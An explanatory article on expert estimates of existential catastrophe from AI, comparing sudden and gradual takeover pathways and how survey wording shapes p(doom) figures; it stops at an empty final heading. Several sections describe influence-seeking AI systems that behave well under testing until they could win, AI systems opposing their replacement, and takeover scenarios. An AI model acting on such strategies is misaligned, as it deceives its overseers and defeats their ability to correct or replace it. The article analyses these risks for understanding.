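# Expert estimates of existential catastrophe from AI and how they divide between sudden and gradual pathways

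## What does an expert estimate when giving a probability of catastrophe from AI?

Researchers, forecasters and people who work at AI companies have estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has given less than 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has given at least 99.9% within a hundred years. Estimates vary partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

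One of these estimates drew wide public attention in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), agreed that AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote in a post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or AI smarter than the smartest humans. The estimate was his own, not the company's, and he later called the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

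On 9 September, the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about the 10% figure. Hinton said it "seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but he also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports all three remarks.

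Hubinger's statement is precise by the standards of the field because it gives both an outcome and a deadline. But "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%, and he did not say whether a person killing everyone with an AI-designed virus would count, or whether he expects governments to step in before the end of the decade. Hinton's remark is less precise. In 2024 he had put the existential threat at more than 50%, with no deadline, so the two statements don't show whether he has become less worried or was just answering a narrower question.

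The meaning of an expert's probability of catastrophe from AI depends on which outcome counts, when it must happen by, what part AI must play in it, and how the rest of society is assumed to respond.

### The outcome

Extinction is the narrowest outcome in common use. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI, told CNN in a report carried by Scripps News that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". Disempowerment is a wider outcome in which humans permanently lose most of their influence over the future, whether or not people die.

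One person can give very different probabilities for most humans dying and for humanity's future being irreversibly damaged. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, reproduces two estimates made in 2023 by Paul Christiano, who developed the now standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. He put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built, and 46% on humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. At least 26 percentage points of the 46% therefore come from scenarios in which most people are still alive. Press coverage that spring reported his estimate as a 50% chance of "doom", without distinguishing the two outcomes.

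Forecasting studies often define catastrophe by the number of deaths instead, because a third party can check it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments and expert panels, asks about a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Estimates depend heavily on the threshold. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median probability of a global catastrophe from AI by the same year was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

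Extinction is a much higher threshold than that. Rose Hadshar reports that in a tournament the institute held in 2022, superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave a 0.01% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance of extinction, a hundred times lower.

Counting only deaths can miss an existential catastrophe, though. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values would govern the world, but the economy might boom and the human population might stay at eight billion. A question about deaths would then resolve as "no catastrophe". People who write forecasting questions have tried to cover such cases but found it hard to specify how to determine whether a dystopia is unrecoverable. One suggested test is whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture humans. A death count probably misses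 a slow loss of control, with no single decisive event, most easily.

### The deadline

The probability of catastrophe can only stay the same or rise as the period gets longer. The philosopher Toby Ord also gives 10%, but for the next hundred years. If the risk were the same every year, Ord's figure would come to about 0.1% a year and Hubinger's floor to about 1%, a tenfold difference. When the Forecasting Research Institute told experts to assume rapid AI progress, their median estimates were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

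Some people estimate the probability of catastrophe over a period that starts with an event rather than on a date. Christiano's 46% covers the ten years after somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, whether that happens in 2030 or 2130. To turn it into a forecast for a calendar year, a reader would also need his probability that such AI exists by then. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the first year after roughly human-level AI. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% for an undefined period.

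The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Tim Harford, who described it in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, noted that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Defining the terms still helps, because it shows which estimates can be compared. The keeper of a database of such estimates, commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, warned that most are not directly comparable. One example was a figure by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that covers only the years before 2070 and only one type of scenario.

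### The part AI plays

Whether a catastrophe counts as "from AI" depends on the definition, for example when a terrorist group uses a chatbot to design a pathogen or a false alarm from a military AI system sets off a nuclear war. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told CNN that AI amplifies some of the risk of nuclear war but that the material danger still lies in the weapons. Two people with the same beliefs about the world could therefore give different estimates, because one agrees with Lin and leaves out most nuclear scenarios while the other includes them.

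For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They put harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon under "weapons and cyberattacks", and harm that could come from misuse, accident or misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) under "dangerous capabilities". The experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.0% for the first category and 21.5% for the second. Adding the two would be a mistake, since an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, which is a much lower bar than extinction.

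A very broad definition would count every existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI system would have prevented, so the definition combines the risks of too much AI with those of too little.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each expert's probability of a global catastrophe from AI with the same expert's probability of one from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median share for AI was about two-thirds. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. The disagreement is partly factual, but part of it seems to be about which catastrophes to count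 as caused by AI.

### The response of society

An estimate also depends on how the expert expects people to respond to the dangers of AI. Optimists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) point to nuclear power and the Y2K computer bug, where the predicted disasters mostly didn't happen because governments and companies fixed problems as they came up. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists likewise reasoned that smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. An expert who expects such responses will give a low probability even if they think AI would be very dangerous without them.

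This is the difference between an all-things-considered estimate, which includes whatever precautions the speaker expects, and an estimate conditional on no further precautions. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Take a researcher who thinks it an even bet whether governments and companies adopt strong precautions. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if they do and at 18% if they do not. Her all-things-considered estimate weights each figure by the chance that its condition holds:

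0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%

A colleague might think precautions are useless and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% with or without them. His all-things-considered estimate is also 10%, so a list of expert opinions would show the same number for both of them, even though she has a strong reason to campaign for precautions and he has none.

(Forecasters sometimes write such figures as odds, the probability that something happens set against the probability that it does not. Her 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and her 18% is about 1 to 4.6. Odds make small probabilities easier to tell apart: 1% is 1 to 99, while 0.1% is 1 to 999.)

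MIRI objects to asking people for a single number because of this gap. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a note on the book's website calls the practice "defeatist". Two people may give the same high probability, one because they think the world mostly cannot prevent a catastrophe and the other because they think it could but won't. If most experts hold the second view and the public assumes the first, the note argues, high numbers could discourage efforts that would have worked. MIRI would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response.

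Experts can give separate probabilities for different assumptions about precautions. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for one set of estimates assuming "business as usual", with no new precautions specific to AI, and another assuming pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 17% to 9% for misalignment. On average, then, these experts think moderate effort would remove a bit less than half of the risk in both categories. The comparison is rough because the researchers described each scenario in a single sentence, so different experts may have pictured different policies.

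An all-things-considered estimate is useful for comparing AI with pandemics as a threat to one's children's lives, because it includes the chance that politicians do nothing. Someone choosing a policy needs the two conditional estimates instead. Hubinger and Hinton did not say which kind they were giving. Their phrasing suggests the all-things-considered kind, but this is a guess.

"All things considered" can also mean adjusted for other people's opinions, rather than for precautions, which causes some confusion. Hinton has described his own impression of the risk as above 50%, but puts it at 10–20% once he allows for the views of people who disagree with him.

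### Who gives the numbers

AI researchers mostly give estimates in surveys, and many respondents do not work on safety. Safety specialists such as Hubinger and Christiano tend to have detailed scenarios in mind. Superforecasters usually know less about AI but have a track record on other questions. Public figures, including company founders and Nobel laureates, often give a number because an interviewer asked for one. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed that an interviewer's range of 10% to 90% roughly matched his own. In 2026, AI systems also produced estimates. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2030 at under 0.5%.

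A summary of several experts' estimates depends on whether it uses the mean or the median. If the researcher from the example, who says 10%, is on a panel with four others who say 1%, 4%, 5% and 80%, the mean (the sum divided by the number of people) is 20%, and the median (the middle estimate) is 5%. If the most worried member moves from 80% to 95%, the mean rises to 23% and the median stays at 5%. A headline about "what experts think" can use either figure, and when opinions are this lopsided, one can be four times the other.

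### The term p(doom)

People in the field call all of these numbers p(doom), from the mathematical notation for a probability, but they don't agree on what counts as doom or by when it would have to happen. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. He was writing about doom from any cause, not just AI. He thought people consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected that they wanted attention. His example was *Our Final Century*, in which the astronomer Martin Rees had mentioned a probability of 0.5.

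The term caught on as shorthand among the forum's readers and AI researchers, and came to refer only to AI. It spread further in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a fellow AI pioneer, began to warn the public. The following year, an Australian rock band named its record label p(doom) Records. In late September 2026, two weeks after Hubinger's post, Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" but doubted that the "ritual exchange" of estimates was a good way to start a serious conversation. MIRI similarly complains that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers like baseball cards and forget that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be reason enough to shut the field down.

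## How would a sudden catastrophe differ from a gradual one?

People who give the same p(doom) may be picturing different catastrophes. On a sudden pathway, one decisive event or a short series of events kills or disempowers humanity. On a gradual pathway, many small losses add up and no single event decides the outcome. Either pathway can end in an AI takeover, since the term means that AI governs the world afterwards, however it came to power.

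The two pathways call for different precautions. A test that catches an AI system plotting against its developers might prevent a sudden catastrophe, but it would do little to protect a society that hands over its decisions one at a time to AI systems that work as intended.

### The sudden pathway

In the best-known version of a sudden catastrophe, a single AI system becomes far more capable than people, has aims that conflict with theirs, and takes control when it gets the opportunity.

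The capability in question is usually superintelligence, though an extreme ability in one area might be enough. The argument also requires a reason to expect harmful aims, since an intelligent system need not be hostile. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds that reason in two theses associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system with any level of intelligence can have any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because their bodies are usable raw material.

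The theses show that a capable system could have dangerous aims, but not that developers would build one. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think they might do so by accident. Training a modern AI system means searching through many possible behaviors and keeping whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also score well, because doing good work is a good way to gain influence, so the score can't distinguish it from a system that only aims to do the job. One reason for optimism is that training changes a system in small steps, so it may settle into roughly the right behavior before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

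An influence-seeking AI system that would lose a fight with humans today has a strong reason to behave well until it could win. Stricter tests may not help, because a system that can work out what the testers want to see can show it to them. Its chance of winning also depends on how much of the world it can reach. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, the standard account of sudden catastrophe assumes that markets, factories, power grids and communications are so closely connected that control of one quickly leads to control of the others.

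In the sudden scenario, a superintelligent system eventually acts in a way that people can't undo. This last step makes the pathway sudden, even if the earlier ones take years. More computing power makes the system more capable, which helps it get still more computing power and makes it harder for anyone to intervene. In this scenario, the process has no natural limit.

### The gradual pathway

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI system has to seize power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them to some extent, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more importantly because all three need people to function. Nobody has ever seen how they would behave without that need.

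People are both the economy's workforce and its customers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labor for over a century. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to companies that don't, and wages will stop being households' main source of income. The expectation of automation speeds this up, because students have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, and employers have less reason to pay for the training. Skilled people then become scarcer, which increases the need for AI.

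People could then face relative disempowerment or, more severely, absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, they stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Most economic activity might eventually go into building computing infrastructure for purposes that no human chose. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, expects this kind of handover to end in extinction through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict.

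Until now, beliefs that ruin the communities that hold them have tended to disappear along with those communities, which limits the damage. If AI systems write, spread and increasingly consume cultural material, a belief could survive without human followers. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence that an entire ideology could sustain itself this way, particularly since companies now usually adjust their models to prevent this behavior.

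States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers and police officers will refuse orders. Countries that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens can be less responsive to them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. With automated police and surveillance, it could also stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them what the existing law is, which laws to pass and how to write them.

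Kulveit and colleagues argue that people cannot count on these systems to keep each other in check. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and they would have to rely on it staying benevolent. Each loss of influence also makes the next one easier, because companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion, which removes obstacles to further automation.

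None of this requires a misaligned AI system in the usual sense, since every system could do exactly what its owner asked. Christiano had earlier described a slow failure, which he calls "going out with a whimper", in which the systems do have slightly wrong goals. In his account, AI makes it much easier to pursue what is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what people actually want, such as less crime. For a while people notice the gap and correct the measures. Eventually correcting them becomes too complicated for humans, so they give that job to AI as well, which also pursues something measurable. People would really be getting richer for some of that time, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

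### How people lose their say in decisions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to make this kind of loss measurable using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

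Take a committee of five people who decide by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three people out of five. AI can reduce their influence through three mechanisms:

- Disenfranchisement means that automation removes people from the decision. If the committee shrinks to three, any two members can decide, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three.
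- AI enfranchisement means that AI systems become members. If they take two of the five seats, only one of the ten minimal coalitions is entirely human, but every coalition still needs at least one person. If they take a third seat, they can outvote the people.
- Agenda control means that AI systems choose which options the committee sees. All five members may still be human, and a head count would show no change.

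In the second case, the third replacement is no larger than the first two, but after it people can no longer block a decision the AI systems agree on. Small steps can cross a threshold without anyone treating the last one as special. Agenda control is even harder to notice, because people don't miss options they never knew about, as Boudreaux explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026).

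The researchers propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In their model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would seem to fit that description too, so the membership matters as much as the number. A harder problem is that official membership can mislead, since someone who approves every AI recommendation is still officially a human decision-maker. Boudreaux therefore also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide.

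### Slow build-up with a sudden end

Kasirzadeh calls the standard sudden catastrophe "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a triggering event causes an abrupt and irreversible collapse. A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system that can reach nearly every part of society, while an accumulative one starts with many different AI systems that each damage particular parts. That damage then spreads and compounds as society becomes less able to repair itself.

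Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, people can't tell real news from fabrications, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Because the world was already weakened, it doesn't recover from a blackout that it might otherwise have survived.

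One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and she points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that a local problem can become global, but not that the damage would be permanent, as it must be for a catastrophe to count as existential.

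The trigger distinguishes her account from *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people can lose all their influence without any crisis. The two accounts are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, defines gradual loss of control as a build-up that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe, but it takes its worked example from *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to live.

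The second part of Christiano's essay, "going out with a bang", also combines a slow build-up with an abrupt end, but its AI systems have aims of their own. Influence-seeking systems spread through the economy by being useful. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once, and from then on the systems have less reason to cooperate. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few systems stop behaving as intended. This makes the crisis worse, more systems do the same, and people can't regain control. Small failures beforehand might have served as warnings, but if developers were good at fixing those early, there might never have been one large enough to prompt a serious response.

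### Three meanings of "slow" and "fast"

Writers on AI risk use "slow" and "fast" for at least three things: how quickly AI capabilities grow, how quickly the harm happens, and how long the loss takes to become irreversible. A catastrophe can be fast in one of these senses and slow in another.

| Scenario | Growth in capability | Harm | When the loss becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Usually fast | Fast | Around the decisive act |
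| Critch's "flash economy" | Fast | Slow, after a boom | Within about two years |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Can be slow | Slow | No clear date |
| "Whimper" (Christiano) | Fairly slow | Slow | No clear date |
| "Bang" (Christiano) | Fairly slow | Fast | During a crisis |
| Accumulative collapse (Kasirzadeh) | Can be slow | Slow, then fast | At or soon after the trigger |

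Very fast capability growth can still lead to gradual harm, as in Critch's flash economy scenario. After a breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world's industries among themselves. The first year is wonderful for most people, who get free housing and food. By the second year, people depend completely on the machine economy and can no longer oppose it. The systems keep maximizing production and, without attacking anyone, gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

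Tom Davidson, a researcher who modeled how growth in computing power could drive AI progress, also expects capabilities to grow quickly but without a single jump. In his forecast, as *Tales of takeover in CCF world* on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes it, people would hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability. A few years of very fast progress could therefore lead to delegation on a scale that others imagine taking decades.

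Still, the speed of capability growth affects which pathway is more likely. Christiano expects that with fast enough growth, events would look more like the standard story of one system taking over, because companies and governments would have less time to spread AI through society first. So an expert who predicts a "fast takeoff" (very rapid growth in AI capability) gives some evidence about which pathway they expect, but doesn't specify it.

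Irreversibility is the hardest of the three to assign a date to. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". A slow loss could have such a moment, although his wording, taken literally, seems to rule out a gradual pathway. The moment could be the last day on which people were still able to reverse the loss, even if nothing unusual happened that day. Historians might not be able to identify it afterwards.

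*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) explains how people might let that day pass. Individual companies and governments lose out if they give up AI while their competitors keep it. Powerful people who profit from AI resist regulation. And since life is improving in many ways, it is unclear whether there is a problem to fix. These obstacles could delay a response for a long time. Clarke adds two reasons the delay could become permanent: society may become unable to function without AI, and the AI systems may oppose being replaced. Boudreaux makes similar points in his interview with RAND: people may have lost the skills to take over again, removing AI from so many institutions would be very expensive, and AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back.

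One of Clarke's historical parallels is the British colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. By the time the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and armed conflict, the Māori had lost much of their control over their own future. The parallel illustrates well how sensible individual choices can lead to a collective loss. It is a weaker example of a purely gradual pathway, because war helped make the loss permanent.

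### Hard cases

Under these definitions, a catastrophe caused by a paperclip maximizer is clearly sudden, and one that results from a century of quietly delegating decisions to AI is clearly gradual. Many plausible catastrophes fall in between, and forecasters who agree about every event in one could still disagree about whether it was sudden or gradual.

Suppose governments spend fifteen years handing policing, logistics and defense to AI systems, and one night the systems depose them. This catastrophe is sudden if we classify it by when the harm occurs, but the outcome may have been settled long before. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who are collectively much more powerful than humanity. He argued that people would eventually be unable to reverse the delegation, because almost everyone doing anything in the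 world, most of them AI systems, wouldn't want them to.

A coup should be classified by whether people could still have taken back control the day before. If they could, the pathway was sudden; otherwise it was gradual, and the coup only revealed a loss that had already happened. Christiano describes an extreme version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that nobody obeys, though they may have lost control years earlier. This rule is hard to apply because the only sure way to find out whether people can take back control is to try.

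Suppose AI turns a border dispute into a nuclear war that ends civilization, through fabricated evidence and automated weapons. On one reasonable rule, this is a catastrophe from AI only if the war would probably not have happened, or would have been survivable, without AI. Whether the pathway was sudden or gradual depends on a separate test, which is whether civilization would have collapsed anyway if a lesser shock, such as a financial crisis, had occurred instead of the war. If the war would have destroyed even a healthy society, the pathway was sudden, however long the tensions had been building. If society was already so fragile that a financial crisis could have destroyed it, the pathway was gradual in the way Kasirzadeh describes.

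A conflict could also break out over AI itself. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people act on what they expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing power to AI could therefore cause a political upheaval before AI is capable of taking power. The criticism is fair but somewhat overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, though they expect competition to defeat it. If Jedlička is right, some gradual pathways will stop or reverse, and others will become sudden when people fight back. A war that destroyed civilization while humans still held power would count as sudden under the replacement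 rule, even if decades of gradual change had provoked it.

People might welcome a peaceful handover to AI. Boudreaux told RAND that losing control might feel like "a convenience, a relief". A result that people are happy with can still be a catastrophe, odd as that may seem. *What is lock in*, a post about how features of the world become permanent, quotes Ord's category for this from his book *The Precipice*. In a "desired dystopia", people want the world they live in, but they are misguided, and it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

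Under the rule here, which follows Ord, the judgment would depend on whether people could still change their minds and how much worse their future is than the one they gave up, regardless of whether they approve at the time. If they can take control back, they are not permanently disempowered, however much they delegate. If they can't, whether this is a catastrophe depends on one's values. Kulveit and colleagues would call it an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it chooses. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might not call it a catastrophe.

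If people willingly handed control to AI, the pathway would usually be gradual, because they would do it through many convenient choices. But if a referendum irrevocably gave an AI system command of the army and the power to change the constitution, the pathway would be sudden, because that one event would be decisive, even though nobody got hurt.

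## What do surveys of AI researchers find, and how much depends on the wording?

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for one probability that covers sudden and gradual pathways together. The most widely quoted surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 5% chance of human extinction often quoted in press reports is the median answer, and the questions behind it also cover disempowerment. In the 2023 survey, the mean was between 9% and 19.4%, depending on the question.

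### The 2023 survey

The 2023 survey is still the main reference point, although it is now three years old. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first released the results as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in October 2025. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts.

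AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. It offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. In October 2023, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The basic question was how likely it is that "future AI advances" will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The second question replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a time limit of 100 years to the basic question.

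Nearly everyone also answered a more general question. They assumed that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave probabilities adding to 100% for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
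|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

These medians have barely changed over time. The general question had a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the first two extinction wordings had the same medians in 2022 as in 2023. But expectations about AI progress changed a lot. In 2022, respondents as a group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060, and in 2023 they gave it the same chance by 2047. It is a little surprising that the risk estimates didn't rise, since an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. Respondents may think the timing makes little difference, or they may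 use 5% as a default for risks they consider unlikely but still take seriously.

Grace and colleagues cite a lower estimate from a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's team surveyed researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and the median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

We can't tell from the survey how much of the 5% is extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace lists this as one of its main limitations and notes that some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction. A respondent who thinks people would survive under the permanent control of AI systems and one who thinks everybody would die could both answer 5%. For the same reason, nobody can calculate from these answers how much of the risk comes from each pathway. Another part of the survey included a scenario in which near-full automation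 leaves most people economically powerless, and 47% of those asked thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But ratings of concern reflect both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be.

### Why the mean is three times the median

On the basic wording, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The gap comes from a large minority who gave high numbers. Everyone in the lower half of the sample answered 5% or less, so that half can contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The upper half must contribute the other 13.7 points or more, which means that its average answer was at least 27.4%:

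0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 27.4% = 16.2%

The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so about a quarter of respondents gave estimates of roughly 20% or more.

Nearly half of respondents in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys put the chance at 10% or more, so a median of 5% does not show a consensus around 5%. It also doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe, a misreading that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* corrects.

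The median is also sensitive to small changes in the answers, because people tend to give round numbers. On the basic wording, 47% of the 1,321 respondents gave at least 10%. If about 40 more had done so, the median would have risen from 5% to about 10%, since few people answer 6% or 7%. On the second wording, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median was twice as high even though the two distributions were fairly similar.

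### Naming a cause, setting a deadline, listing alternatives

Still, the second wording should not have produced higher answers. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't be greater than the total for all such ways. Yet the mean was 3.2 points higher, which is more than chance would easily explain in samples of this size, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction.

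Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, in which a more specific story can seem more likely than a general one because it is easier to imagine. Some respondents may instead have misread the question and estimated how likely a catastrophe would be *if* humans couldn't control AI. In either case, a survey that names a vivid cause will probably get higher estimates than one that doesn't.

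Adding a 100-year deadline had a weaker effect. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean was 14.4% with the deadline and 16.2% without it. Taken literally, the two means imply that nearly nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century. Respondents could coherently believe that, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. Each person saw only one version, so the survey can't show whether any individual would have answered the other differently.

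The general question had the lowest mean, 9%, even though respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise estimates if anything. The format probably explains the low figure. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so every point they gave to catastrophe had to come from another outcome, such as a good or neutral one. People asked only about catastrophe aren't prompted to consider the alternatives. The outcomes in the questions aren't identical, so this comparison is only suggestive.

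### Fixed dates against fixed probabilities

The survey directly tested one effect of question format, using its questions about when AI will reach various milestones. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take until high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were given fixed dates and estimated the probability for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Both formats give points on the same curve of probability over time, so the answers should agree on average.

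The two question formats gave different answers. The even-odds date was 17 years away, in 2040, with fixed probabilities, and 34 years away, in 2057, with fixed dates. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

This matters for estimates of catastrophe that have a deadline. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the risk by 2050 and thinks that AI becomes dangerous only once it outperforms people at everything. If she has 2040 in mind for that, things could go wrong during the ten years before the deadline, but if she has 2057 in mind, the danger will probably start after it. Her estimate could therefore change substantially depending on how an earlier question led her to think about dates.

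The gap was even larger between questions about tasks and questions about occupations. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so a difference of 69 years is hard to justify. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the task questions included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

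### Percentages against odds

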